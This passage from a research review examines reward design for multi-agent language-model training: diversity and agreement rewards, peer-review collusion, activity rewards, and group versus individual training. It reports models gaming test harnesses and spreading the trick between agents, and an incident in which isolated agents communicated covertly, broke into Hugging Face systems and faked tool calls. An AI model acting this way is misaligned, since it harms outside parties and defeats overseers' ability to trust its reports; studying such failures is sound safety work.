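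At temperature 2, incoherent text had very low cross-run diversity. A plausible explanation is that a random mixture of fragments gives roughly the same average embedding in every run, whereas runs that each repeat a few fragments have distinct averages. The score can therefore rise or fall when language breaks down, so detecting the breakdown requires a separate check on coherence.

### What a coherence condition could change

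Multiplying diversity by quality, as DARLING does, would not work with this formula. The logarithms make almost every reward negative, so nonsense with a quality of 0 would get a reward of 0, which is higher than the −0.68 for the sensible reply with a quality of 0.8. A designer could instead use the distances without the logarithm. The sensible reply would then get $0.8 \times (0.7 \times 0.4 + 0.3 \times 0.5) = 0.34$ and the nonsense 0. Giving every incoherent message a fixed low reward would also work.

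If the quality score is reliable, either change would remove the incentive for nonsense, but the conversation might still not be good. An agent could write a clear paragraph about volcanoes, then one about tax law, then one about baking. Each message would be coherent and far from the previous ones, and a judge that reads messages one at a time would accept them all. The condition would also have to cover how messages connect, but a strict version would penalize the changes of subject that the diversity term rewards.

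Another possibility is that coherent candidates rarely differ much. If all six stay close to the existing topic, the algorithm can only reinforce the least similar of them, and the conversation might level off again at a slightly greater distance.

The experiment therefore shows that this reward failed, but not that diversity rewards fail in general. It used only one small model, one set of weights and three runs. Kong and colleagues cite DARLING as an inspiration but left out its quality factor, and they acknowledge that other rewards or training procedures may behave differently. DARLING and Team-GRPO maintained diversity with rewards that include quality, but only for single responses, not for conversations of 200 rounds.

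### A single agent reaches a similar plateau

The levelling-off may have little to do with conversation. Kong and colleagues also ran a single agent for 200 rounds, in which it read only its own earlier messages. Its distance from the start rose early and then more slowly, as in the groups. Within-run diversity did not differ significantly between one agent and three for any of the four models.

Agreement between agents doesn't seem necessary for low diversity either. The researchers altered the internal activations of a Llama model, which reduced its tendency to agree with people by 58% on a standard test. Groups of the altered model were not significantly more diverse.

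They propose that the plateau occurs because a model's earlier text makes similar text more likely later. Some attention heads, components that let a model look back at earlier tokens, retrieve what followed a phrase the last few times it appeared. In one analysis of transcripts, the model's top prediction matched the most common continuation so far in 61% of cases. This fits the explanation but doesn't establish that copying causes the plateau. If it does, rewarding agents for disagreeing with each other wouldn't address the problem, because an agent repeats itself even when it has nobody to agree with.

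Interaction still made some difference. For two of the four models, separate runs were significantly more alike with one agent than with three, while a third model tended to show the opposite.

### Fifty groups with the same topic

*Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026) studied a more practical task, in which groups of agents discussed a research topic and each group wrote one proposal. For every set-up, 50 separate groups worked on each of 20 topics, mostly using DeepSeek-V3. The main measure was the Vendi Score of the proposals, which agreed with expert judgments of diversity in 87% of comparisons. It measures whether separate groups reach different ideas, so it is closer to cross-run diversity than to variety within a conversation.

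The table shows the effect of the roles that the prompts assigned.

| Group | Vendi Score |
|---|---|
| Early-career researchers as equals | 8.08 |
| Senior leader with junior members | 6.93 |
| Mixed seniority | 6.08 |
| No assigned roles | 5.57 |
| Experts from different fields | 4.65 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that authority suppresses diversity, but the table only partly supports this. Groups with a leader scored higher on diversity than groups without roles. Senior agents talking as equals were more diverse than junior ones, so the researchers blame the combination of expertise and hierarchy.

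There is better evidence that leaders narrow the discussion itself. Members opened with deferential phrases in about 61% of leader-led sessions and with disagreement in fewer than 1%. Their messages had an average similarity of 0.63 to the leader's opening. In the groups of junior equals, later messages had an average similarity of 0.44 to the first speaker's. However, the junior groups wrote more than three times as much per session, so part of their lead in diversity could come from longer discussions.

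The drop in diversity came with a modest gain in quality. An LLM judge gave the interdisciplinary proposals 8.50 out of 10 overall and the junior groups' proposals 7.88, but rated the junior groups' proposals the most workable.

The study reports that the Vendi Score per agent fell from 1.03 with three agents to 0.47 with seven. This ratio exaggerates the problem. Groups of every size produced 50 proposals per topic, so there is no reason to expect seven agents to produce more than twice the diversity of three. Multiplying each score by the number of agents gives totals of about 3.1 and 3.3, so adding agents increased diversity slightly rather than reducing it.

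Limiting communication helped more. Groups whose members wrote down ideas privately before talking began with the most diverse ideas. Groups that split into random subgroups each round regained diversity midway and kept criticizing each other's ideas the longest. Both methods delay when everyone has read the same messages. A training episode can include them without changing the reward, but Chen and colleagues tested them only with prompts.

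The effect of model strength is less clear. More heavily *aligned* models (those trained more to follow instructions and human preferences) produced a narrower range of proposals without a matching gain in quality. These models also differ in other ways, so alignment may not be the cause. GPT-5.1 groups stayed within a narrow range under every role and communication structure tried, which seems to conflict with the study's claim that diversity collapses mainly because of how agents interact and not because of the models.

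### Better ideas than human teams

A third study seems to point in the opposite direction. *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 4,541 ideas from groups of language models with 341 from 114 human teams. Teams had three or six members and worked on six problems, such as plastic waste, staff turnover and an imaginary pandemic. Five people rated the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing their source, and the creativity score was the product of the two ratings.

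| Source | Novelty | Usefulness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of models | 0.532 | 0.583 | 0.297 |
| Human teams | 0.309 | 0.569 | 0.151 |

The difference in creativity is 1.5 standard deviations, which is very large, and comes almost entirely from novelty.

Most of this advantage doesn't depend on conversation. Single agents already scored between 0.253 and 0.306. GPT-4.1 scored 0.253 alone and 0.298 in its best group set-up, so the gap between human teams and one agent was more than twice the gap between one agent and a group. Choosing the best of several set-ups also favours the groups, because some will do well by luck. With the reasoning model o3 on its high setting, the gain was only 0.039 (p = 0.04). As in the diversity study, bigger groups brought no clear benefit. GPT-4.1 groups averaged 0.280 with three members and 0.271 with six.

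### How the findings fit together

Hu and colleagues rate each idea separately, while the other two studies measure how far apart texts are. Suppose ten model groups all tell the clinic manager to enter patients who keep their appointments in a prize draw, and raters give this idea 0.6 for novelty and 0.6 for usefulness. Ten human teams make ten unrelated suggestions, each rated 0.3 for novelty and 0.6 for usefulness. The models score higher on creativity, 0.36 to 0.18, but their ideas have a Vendi Score of 1, compared with 10 for the human ideas. Both results are correct because the creativity score has no explicit penalty for repetition, though raters who read the same suggestion ten times might mark it down.

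The task and the length of the conversation also matter. A group with a concrete problem can stop once it has a good solution, so it doesn't need to keep finding new subjects. When agents talk for 1,000 rounds without a task, most of their movement happens near the beginning. Chen and colleagues found that in their shorter discussions, the range of ideas within a session grew over the rounds, even though separate groups ended with similar proposals.

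The human comparison groups also differ. A small team that has to agree on a solution may hold back unusual ideas, while a Reddit thread collects comments from many people who don't need to agree. Models could plausibly produce more novel ideas than the team but a narrower range of ideas than the thread.

The studies all indicate that variety within a conversation can be useful. Hu and colleagues found that conversations that moved away from a single theme tended to produce more creative ideas, for both models and people. But this finding is a correlation, and features of the conversation's path explained only 8.6% of the variation in the models' creativity scores, so it is weak support for directly rewarding distance from a theme.

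Testing this account would require rating each idea and measuring the differences between ideas in the same experiment. The right measure depends on how people will use the answers. A manager who consults one group once needs a good idea, whether or not another group would have suggested it. A health service that consults 50 groups to find alternatives needs the groups to differ, and high ratings for each idea won't show whether they do.

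## Group rewards that produce the wrong collective outcome

Rewards for agreement, for approving each other's work and for keeping many agents busy can fail as badly as a diversity reward, each for a different reason.

The score may mismeasure the group's result, as when the reward for embedding distance led agents to write nonsense. Or the score may measure the result well but teach the members the wrong behaviour. In the contradiction audit, F1 was a sensible measure of the group's list, but giving every member the same F1 score taught groups of four to make many more false claims. Finally, a group may reach its goal in a way that harms people outside it. Suppose the clinic manager rewards the agents for reducing missed appointments, and they stop booking patients who have missed one before. The measure is accurate and missed appointments fall, but those patients lose their care.

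| Error | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The score mismeasures the result | Training experiments with diversity rewards. For approval without evidence, a derivation and tests of untrained agents. |
| Members learn the wrong behaviour from a correct score | Training experiments that keep the task reward and change how agents learn from it |
| Outsiders bear the cost | A real incident in which the role of the training reward is unclear |

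The remedy depends on whether the problem is the group score itself or what members learn from it. Better credit assignment can correct what members learn, but when the score rewards the wrong outcome, better credit assignment only helps them raise that score faster.

### Agreement as a condition for reward

*Learning to Negotiate* rewards two copies of Qwen3-14B only if they agree. They receive a dilemma, such as who should get a hospital's last ventilator, and opposed aims, such as minimizing cost and paying for the best resources. After each round of messages, GPT-4o-mini checks whether they have agreed on a concrete plan. It also grades agreed plans from 0 to 5, and pairs that don't agree within seven rounds get 0.

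Giving a zero for failing to agree creates pressure to settle. Suppose the current proposal would get a 4 and more discussion could raise it to a 5. Continuing raises the expected reward only if the risk of ending without an agreement is below 20%. If the current proposal would get a 2 and a better one would get a 4, the risk must be below 50%. An agent with good reasons to refuse may therefore get a higher expected reward by giving in.

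During training, the agreement rate on held-out dilemmas rose from about 91% to 97%, and the average number of rounds fell from about 2.3 to 1.9. The researchers interpret this as greater efficiency but acknowledge that faster agreement could also mean premature compromise. They also tested a model trained alone on open-ended questions, and the table shows how it compares when the models' replies are sampled at random. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5.2 rated a model's solution better at resolving the conflict than the untrained model's, excluding cases where its choice changed with the order of the solutions.

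| Model | Rounds to agreement | Win rate against the untrained model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 2.07 | – |
| Trained alone | 1.67 | 41.8 |
| Trained by negotiating | 1.64 | 63.0 |

The two trained models were almost equally fast, but one produced worse solutions than the untrained model and the other produced better ones, so speed alone is not evidence of efficiency.

The comparison also gives reason to doubt that the zero reward caused the speed-up. The model trained alone never faced that penalty, and only about 3% of the other model's training negotiations ended without agreement. Both models were trained towards *Collective Agency*, an ideal that combines knowledge, concern for others, the power to act and continued growth. Both negotiators are also prompted to pursue this ideal, so proposals written in its terms may be easier to accept.

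The win rates support the researchers' interpretation, but they don't rule out capitulation, because a good solution to the dilemma may still fail to serve one agent's aim. The judge of agreement is instructed to reject unwilling surrender, but an agent could give in politely and pass. Measuring how well the solution serves each agent's aim would be a better test, and the researchers propose this for future work.

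The grades are another weak point. When GPT-5.2 regraded 100 of the negotiations, its grades correlated at only 0.24 with those from GPT-4o-mini. Inconsistency in GPT-5.2 can't explain this, since its own two rounds of grading correlated at 0.93. The study argues that the training signal is still sound, because solutions with higher training grades also got higher average grades from GPT-5.2. But solutions with a training grade of 4 averaged 3.42 from GPT-5.2, and those with a 5 averaged only 3.58. GRPO compares eight negotiations on the same dilemma, so it may reinforce one over another because of a difference that barely affects the stronger judge's grades.

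A designer could reduce the pressure to give in by scoring a failed negotiation above a bad agreement. If failure earned 2, an agent facing a proposal worth 2 would lose nothing by holding out. *Learning to Negotiate* didn't test this, and it didn't separate the effect of scoring failure at zero from the effects of the rest of the training.

### Training on correct answers instead of agreement

Another option is to leave agreement out of the reward. Nath and Krishnaswamy (2025), in *Learning "Partner-Aware" Collaborators in Multi-Party Collaboration*, trained agents for correctness and measured both correctness and shared understanding. In preliminary experiments, they had found that rewarding consensus often made agents less correct, though they give no figures.

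In one task, four cards show U, S, 8 and 9, and the group must test the rule that every card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choice is to turn over U and 9, because only a vowel paired with an odd number can break the rule. Another agent, played by GPT-4o, makes suggestions over 15 turns. It might suggest turning over the 8, which sounds reasonable but can't reveal a violation.

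Nath and Krishnaswamy argue that standard training does a poor job of teaching an agent to reject bad suggestions, even when it rewards correctness. Their method, Interruptible Collaborative Roleplayer (ICR), adds a penalty based on how much the probability of the agent's reply to a suggestion changes if the prompt also includes a statement that the suggestion won't help. A larger change brings a larger penalty, so the agent loses reward for replies that it would give only because it trusts its partner.

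The table shows results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in conversations. PPO is Proximal Policy Optimization, the method ICR builds on. In the blocks task, the group works out the weights of coloured blocks. The task's score is the share of correct statements multiplied by the number of statements the group has in common.

| Training | Cards: accuracy | Cards: new types of solution | Blocks: score |
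|---|---|---|---|
| Imitating GPT-4o | 0.71 | −0.13 | 5.97 |
| PPO | 0.81 | 2.94 | 7.37 |
| Best other method | 0.82 | 2.94 | 9.56 |
| ICR | 0.88 | 3.35 | 14.06 |

The gap between PPO and ICR suggests that a reward for correctness isn't enough if agents handle their partner's suggestions badly. ICR also led when agents could only choose from a fixed list of positions instead of writing freely.

The evidence on agreement is weaker. For the cards, Nath and Krishnaswamy measure "common ground" by counting the new types of solution raised in the conversation, which indicates breadth rather than agreement. The blocks score rewards shared beliefs only when they are correct. A group that agreed on false weights would score poorly, so this measure is safer than consensus alone.

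ICR's penalty applies to good and bad suggestions alike. Only the task reward gives the agent a reason to keep listening, so the balance between the penalty and the task reward matters. In the card task, a penalty weight of 0.2 worked better than 0.01 or 1.0. The method suits problems where an agent can check a suggestion by reasoning about it. It could do harm in a hidden profile. Agent A can't work out for itself that the coast road floods, so it should change its mind because of Agent B's report, but the penalty would discourage it from doing so.

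### Debaters who abandon correct answers

Language models can conform even when no reward encourages it. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, had groups of three models answer questions separately and then debate for two rounds. In each round, every model read the others' answers and then answered again. The table shows the percentage of majority votes that were correct before and after debate for five of the ten groups. The questions test common sense (CommonSenseQA), general knowledge (MMLU) and school mathematics (GSM8K).

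| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three GPT-4o-mini | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| Two GPT-4o-mini, one Mistral-7B | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| One GPT-4o-mini, two Mistral-7B | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
| One Llama-3.1-8B, two Mistral-7B | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| One of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |

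Debate lowered accuracy in all ten groups on CommonSenseQA, in seven on MMLU and in four on GSM8K. Most standard errors are between one and four points, so many of the smaller changes could be due to chance, but the 12-point drop is too large for chance to be a likely explanation. Wynn and colleagues report that models often switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after reading their peers' reasoning, and tended to agree instead of challenging mistakes.

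These are small, older models that were not trained for debate. The prompt may also have encouraged switching, because the models were given the other answers as advice and asked to update their own. Still, the results suggest that a reward for consensus could strengthen a tendency some models already have. Comparing the final vote with the vote before the debate would reveal this harm and requires no extra computation. *JudgePanel* builds this comparison into the reward by penalizing discussions that turn a correct first judgment into a wrong one.

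### Accepting a peer's work without evidence

Agents that check each other's work can learn to stop checking. *PROVE* (Luo, Fu and colleagues, 2026) studies this in a game designed by Shi, Zhang and Yang. Two agents play ten episodes and remember the earlier ones. In each episode, each agent solves its own task with tools, exchanges messages with the other, and then accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule is to accept only after receiving the complete log of the other agent's tool calls. But in the main version of the game, each agent can send only about 1,000 characters per episode, and a typical log has 3,000 to 17,000, so an agent that follows the rule must always reject.

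The game's team reward gives the pair 10 points for each verdict that matches the truth, whether or not the reviewer had the log. If the other agent's work is correct with probability $p$, accepting without evidence earns $10p$ on average and rejecting earns $10(1-p)$, so accepting earns more whenever $p$ is above one half. The untrained model, Qwen3.6-27B, solves about 87% of its tasks, so accepting earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3. The pair averages 17.4 points per episode if both agents accept everything and 2.6 if both follow the rule.

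The obvious correction is an extra penalty $\lambda$ for accepting incorrect work. Suppose a verdict earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong, and accepting incorrect work costs a further $\lambda$. Accepting without evidence then earns $p - (1-p)(1+\lambda)$ and rejecting earns $(1-p) - p$. Rejecting is better only if

$$\lambda > \frac{4p-2}{1-p} .$$

| Probability that the other agent is right | Penalty needed |
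|---|---|
| 0.60 | 1 |
| 0.87 | 11.4 |
| 0.95 | 36 |
| 0.99 | 196 |

The required penalty rises as agents get better at their tasks, so a fixed penalty that works early in training may later become too small. But with a very large penalty, a few rare mistakes would dominate the training signal.

The untrained agents drifted towards accepting, even though their parameters did not change. After each episode, they received feedback on whether their verdicts had been right and wrote private notes for later. In the first episode, neither agent accepted without the log. When an agent correctly rejected under the rule, the feedback was usually that its verdict was wrong, and many agents wrote notes that relaxed the rule. Over ten episodes, both agents accepted in 65% of cases. Luo and colleagues call this *collusion*, although the agents need no secret plan or intention to deceive.

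This shows that agents respond to the incentive within a conversation. The calculation implies that training on the same reward would make the habit permanent, but Luo and colleagues did not train a model on that reward for comparison.

The proposed remedy, PROVE, keeps the feedback that agents see and changes only the training reward. A program checks whether the complete log reached the reviewer.

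| Evidence | Verdict | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complete log received | Right | +1 |
| Complete log received | Wrong | −1 |
| No complete log | Reject | 0 |
| No complete log | Accept | −1 |

Without the log, rejecting is better for every value of $p$. With the log, a correct verdict earns more than rejecting without evidence, so agents also have a reason to send and read logs. CoSIR applies the same principle to private answers, rewarding them for fitting the evidence instead of for being right.

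Each message, note and verdict gets credit for the verdicts it affects, and each step of an agent's own task gets credit for solving that task. The task credit matters because the same parameters produce both the work and the reviews. After four training updates without it, agents solved 80.8% of their tasks, compared with 86.7% with it.

After twelve updates, Luo and colleagues tested the model on ten new sequences of tasks.

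| Measure (%) | Untrained | PROVE |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents accept without the log | 65.0 | 1.0 |
| Verdicts that accept without the log | 72.5 | 5.5 |
| Own tasks solved | 87.0 | 86.5 |

The first two rows cover the game with short messages, and the last row also covers a version where agents can send complete logs. A trained agent also resisted an untrained partner, accepting without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts. The feedback still marked trained agents' rejections as wrong, but they relaxed the rule in their notes less often, and when they did, they rarely acted on the change.

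Agents can follow the rule without getting better at finding errors. With short messages, the trained agents reject nearly everything, which catches almost all the incorrect work but provides no useful review, since most of the work is correct. The version where complete logs can get through is a more informative test. The published totals imply that the share of verdicts accepting incorrect work fell only from about 9% to 7.5% in that version, or from 18 to 15 verdicts out of 200. Correct approvals backed by the complete log rose from 40.5% to 50.5% of verdicts, so training made approvals better supported, but there is little sign that it made reviewers better at spotting mistakes.

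PROVE also requires a clear definition of sufficient evidence and a check that agents can't tamper with. Its check is so strict that it counted some complete logs as missing because their formatting had changed. PROVE would suit a rule such as approving code only after its tests pass, but not a discussion in which people disagree about what counts as good evidence.

### Rewards for activity

A group can look productive because many agents are working at once. In some systems, an *orchestrator* divides a task, creates other agents to handle the parts and combines their results. According to Zhang's survey, Moonshot trained its Kimi K2.5 system to do this with up to 100 agents and 1,500 steps, and raised the limits to 300 agents and 4,000 steps in K2.6. These are the company's own figures. Rewards for orchestrators can target, among other things Zhang lists, faster work, correct division of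 the task and good use of the results.

Rewarding the number of agents would encourage *pseudo-parallelism*, where many agents run side by side but only a few do useful work. Suppose a group receives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and another 0.1 for every agent it creates. A question needs three separate ten-minute searches, and the group answers correctly 80% of the time however it divides the searches.

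| Arrangement | Time for the searches | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| One agent does all three searches | 30 minutes | 0.9 |
| Three agents do one search each | 10 minutes | 1.1 |
| Three agents search and seven repeat their work | 10 minutes | 1.8 |

Seven redundant agents add 0.7 to the reward without improving the result. A bonus for saving time would remove this incentive, since the last two arrangements take equally long. It would also reward the orchestrator for skipping a search and guessing, so the bonus should apply only to correct answers. Even then, extra agents would not lower the reward unless it also included a penalty for computation. These conclusions come from arithmetic rather than experiments.

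A team reward adds to the problem because it would also credit the seven redundant agents for the answer. Rewarding each agent for its own contribution could help, but comparisons like SHARP's can't distinguish redundant work from a useful backup.

Groups also need to learn when to stop. In his collection, which runs to May 2026, Zhang found no reinforcement-learning method that explicitly trains this decision. CoSIR's agents recognised the right time to stop slightly less often after training than before. Rewarding activity would probably make this worse, because each further step would earn more reward even after the task was finished.

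### Reward hacking that spreads between agents

One agent's habit of cheating on tests can spread to its group. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) gave several models documents about how a testing environment works, then trained them individually to write code that passes tests. The models learned to make the testing program report success without a working solution. The researchers then had two of these models share code or plans with other models that had received no such training.

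A trick counted as confirmed only if the code contained a known trick, passed the ordinary tests and failed a stricter version of them. The table gives the percentage of tasks on which the receiving model used a confirmed trick in its only attempt. The shared code came from other tasks, so it didn't contain the answer.

| Receiving model | Ten code samples from the Qwen model | Ten code samples from the Gemma model | A plan from the Qwen model |
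|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9 | 18.6 | 6.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5 | 14.7 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 40.9 | 15.6 | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 17.4 | 12.1 | 0.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0 | 0.2 | 16.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | not tested |

The rates vary widely, and many of the 14 models tested with code samples stayed near zero. The Qwen model's trick probably spread more easily because it looked like ordinary testing code. A model that resists tricks presented one way may still adopt them when they are presented another way. Llama-3.3-70B did not copy the tricks from code samples but carried them out when they were part of a plan. GPT-5.5 almost never copied a trick on its first attempt, but when it failed a task and retried with the test results and ten samples from the Qwen model, it used one in about a quarter of cases.

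Whether a trick spreads further depends partly on how hard the tasks are. Hu and colleagues model a chain in which each agent sees $k$ passing programs from the previous one. Suppose a small share $x$ of those programs contain the trick. The chance of seeing one is then about $kx$. If an agent that sees one copies it with probability $\theta$, and otherwise writes a genuine passing program with probability $u$, the next share is about

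$$x_{\text{next}} \approx \frac{k\theta}{u}\,x .$$

With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, the multiplier is 0.625 if agents can solve 80% of the tasks, so the trick dies out as genuine solutions displace it. If they can solve only 20%, the multiplier is 2.5 and the trick spreads. In the experiments, the trick persisted in several chains on hard tasks after the original agent had left. In chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, one trick became more common while the comments justifying it became more persuasive.

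Several orchestrators also gave more tasks to the cheating agent than to an honest version of it, because the trick made its record of passed tests look better. When another model combined programs from several agents, the trick sometimes remained in the final version, but almost never when an honest agent's program had also passed.

The original models in the study trained on individual rewards and the receiving models didn't train at all, so the study is not a test of group rewards. A team reward based on the same tests could plausibly make the spread worse, because every member would be rewarded for one agent's trick and training would reinforce the messages that passed it on. If all the agents are copies of one policy, the trick can spread without messages, because an update that makes it more likely for one copy makes it more likely for all of them.

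Hu and colleagues tested two kinds of review. Asking coders to check whether their own programs really solved the problem reduced the tricks for every model tested, but most models still used some. Separate reviewers blocked most tricks, and several let through few or none, but they also rejected some genuine solutions. Most reviewers approved more tricks when they could see that a program had passed the ordinary tests, so hiding that result is an easy precaution. A reviewer that relies on the same flawed score as the training reward adds little protection.

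### Success at outsiders' expense

A reward computed from a group's own results leaves out harm to anyone outside the group unless the designer includes it. Evidence for this error is the hardest to interpret. Luo and colleagues describe an incident in July 2026 during a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI. Agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other used a software repository as a message board and together broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The research organisation METR investigated and found that the agents were trying to get the evaluation's scorer to pass tasks that had no solution.

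The incident shows that a group of agents can harm outsiders while pursuing a score. Nobody compared group-level rewards with individual ones, so it's unclear whether a group-level reward caused the behaviour or whether individual rewards would have prevented it. OpenAI lists several causes, including reward hacking, unauthorized communication and agents adopting goals from one another.

One remedy is to score how a solution affects outsiders. The grading instructions in *Learning to Negotiate* partly do this by deducting marks if a solution coerces people or takes away their choices. But the judge still has to notice who bears the risk. In one dilemma, a therapist's client confesses to a crime for which someone else is in prison. The trained agents agreed to encourage the client to come forward voluntarily, and claimed that this would ensure the prisoner's release. GPT-5.2 preferred their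 solution to the untrained model's plan for an anonymous disclosure, partly because that plan promised too much and left too much to the client. The trained agents' solution has the same two faults, and it has no plan for what the therapist should do if the client refuses, although one of the two negotiators had the aim of pursuing justice for the innocent.

Some harms are better handled by limits that don't depend on the score, such as blocking access to outside systems. Agents must also be unable to tamper with the records used to enforce those limits. In the Hugging Face incident, agents faked tool calls in their own transcripts, so a reward or monitor that relied on those transcripts could have been wrong. Luo and colleagues suggest having the tools sign their outputs, or keeping logs that agents can add to but not change.

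## Group-reward training compared with individual training

Finding out whether group-level rewards work better than individual ones takes controlled experiments, but few of those available change only the reward.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Suppose a designer trains the clinic agents together on a team reward and trains another model alone, and the group picks the right site more often. The reward could explain this result, but so could any of these five differences.

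| Should be the same on both sides | Otherwise |
|---|---|
| Starting model | One side may simply have begun with a better model. |
| Training data | One side may have practised on tasks closer to the test. |
| Training tokens | Three agents talking for four turns write twelve messages per run, so the group gets more practice than an agent who writes one answer. |
| Inference tokens | The group spends more at test time, and a vote among independent answers also improves with more tokens. |
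| Information per agent | The group holds all three private facts between its members, while an agent working alone has one. |

The reward and the choice of training partners are also separate decisions, and many experiments change both at once.

| | One agent trains | Several agents train together |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the agent's own answer | The agent answers questions by itself. | The agents debate, and each earns a reward for its own answer. |
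| Reward for the group's result | The agent works with frozen partners, like MASCOT's director. | The agents debate, and all of them earn the reward for the joint answer. |

If accuracy rises between the top-left and bottom-right cells, either decision could be responsible.

A group's results also depend on its *protocol*, meaning the rules for who speaks, what they read and how the group combines their outputs. As *History Matters* (2026) points out, methods such as MAGRPO train agents within a protocol chosen in advance. An untrained group that follows the same protocol is therefore a useful baseline, because it separates the effect of training from the effect of working together. *MAS-OPD* includes such a baseline.

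### MAPoRL: rewarding an answer for what follows it

MAPoRL, a method from 2025, trains agents together on a reward that is partly individual and partly shared. Each agent first answers a question independently. In every later round, the agents read all the earlier answers and answer again. A separately trained *verifier* model scores each answer for correctness. If $v$ is the score of an agent's answer in round $t$ and $\bar v_{t'}$ is the average score of all agents in a later round $t'$, the reward for that answer is the expected value of

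$$R = \frac{v + \sum_{t'=t+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}\, \bar v_{t'}}{\sum_{t'=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,t'-t}},$$

where $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rounds count. Take two rounds and $\gamma = 1$. If an agent's first answer scores only 0.2 but helps the group reach an average of 0.8, its reward is 0.5. In the last round nothing follows, so the reward is purely individual. A multi-agent version of Proximal Policy Optimization then updates all the agents, each of which has its own parameters for each round.

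The designer can add incentives for correcting oneself and for persuading others.

| Event | Incentive |
|---|---|
| The agent corrects its answer when most others are right | $+\alpha_1$ |
| The agent corrects its answer when most others are wrong | $+\alpha_0$ |
| The agent gives up a right answer | $-\alpha_1$ if most others are right, $-\alpha_0$ if they are wrong |
| The majority becomes right after the agent gave a right answer | $+\beta_1$ |
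| The majority becomes right after the agent gave a wrong answer | $+\beta_0$ |
| The majority becomes wrong | $-\beta_1$ if the agent was right, $-\beta_0$ if it was wrong |

The $\beta_0$ incentive is meant to reward wrong answers that contain something useful. It could also reward a free-rider, since an agent receives it whenever the others fix the majority answer without its help.

The main experiment used two copies of Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, for training and groups of three for testing. The training conversations had three rounds, but the models were trained only on the second and third, so both kinds of group started from the same first answers. The table gives the group's accuracy (%) on GSM8K and on ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another.

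| Test | Group | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Untrained | 67.7 | 68.8 | 64.0 |
| GSM8K | Trained | 67.7 | 79.7 | 80.9 |
| ANLI | Untrained | 48.2 | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| ANLI | Trained | 48.2 | 52.2 | 53.2 |

Letting the untrained agents write answers twice as long did not make their discussions useful. Training changed how the agents used each other's answers, but it did not make them better at mathematics. Given only the question, the trained agents scored 60.4% and 61.1% on GSM8K, and the untrained model scored 60.9%. In the second round on GSM8K, however, training reduced the share of cases in which a right answer turned wrong from 9.1% to 2.3%. Some of this skill carried over to new tasks, since groups trained on ANLI reached 72.0% in the third round on GSM8K.

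Imitation did much worse. The researchers collected 12,800 discussions between untrained agents and trained a model to reproduce the best tenth. Its accuracy was about 11 percentage points below the untrained model's in both later rounds.

The extra incentives made little difference. Setting $\alpha_1$ to 2 added 1.7 percentage points to the gap between answers corrected and answers spoiled when most others were right. The other incentives had effects below 0.3 points. Two columns in the published results for persuasion appear to be swapped, so those results don't show whether rewarding persuasion helps.

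These results are good evidence that agents learn to discuss by practising discussion. They are weaker evidence about the effect of the shared part of the reward, because the main comparison is with untrained agents. A comparison with agents trained with $\gamma$ set to 0 would isolate that effect, since those agents would still train together but each would earn only its own score.

### MAGRPO: one return for everyone

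MAGRPO removes the individual part of the reward. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes the formal model behind MAGRPO, the *decentralized partially observable Markov decision process*. In this model, each agent sees only part of the situation (for a language model, its own prompt) and acts on its own, but all agents share one reward. MAGRPO's update combines an older policy-gradient method for such problems with GRPO's baseline.

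In MAGRPO's writing experiments, a trained pair of models outscored a single untrained model, so the results can't show whether group training beats individual training. A fairer comparison would train one model to write both summaries, using the same score and the same number of tokens. That model might also score high, because the reward mostly measures the format of the summaries.

*Stronger-MAS* compares its groups with single agents trained by reinforcement learning. On planning tasks, accuracy rose from 14–47% with single agents to 96.0–99.5% with groups, the largest advantage for group training in this literature. Average gains were 3.87–7.62% in coding and 9.0–17.93% in mathematics. But a group with several roles also works through a problem differently from a single agent, so the planning result supports the combination of roles, conversation and training, not the team reward in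 particular.

### Preparing a single model for debate

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) make the best case for individual training in *Learning from Self-Debate*. Their method, Self-Debate Reinforcement Learning (SDRL), teaches a model to debate without any partners.

1. The model writes eight independent answers to a mathematics problem, and each earns +1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. The program skips problems on which all eight earn the same.
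2. The program picks two of the answers, either at random or by taking one example each of the two most common results. In the second case it shuffles their order, because otherwise the model could learn to trust whichever comes first.
3. The model reads both answers and writes four or eight new ones, which earn +1 or −1 in the same way.
4. One update trains the model on the first answers and the new ones together.

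Every reward here depends only on whether one answer is correct. The model still practises comparing conflicting solutions and keeping the right one, as MAPoRL's agents learned to do. Training produces a single model that can work alone or in a group of any size.

Liu and colleagues used SDRL to train three Qwen models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The baseline was the same model trained with the same variant of GRPO but without the debate step. In the tests, five copies of a model debated competition mathematics problems for one round. They report that SDRL consistently improved debate performance and also made the model more accurate on its own.

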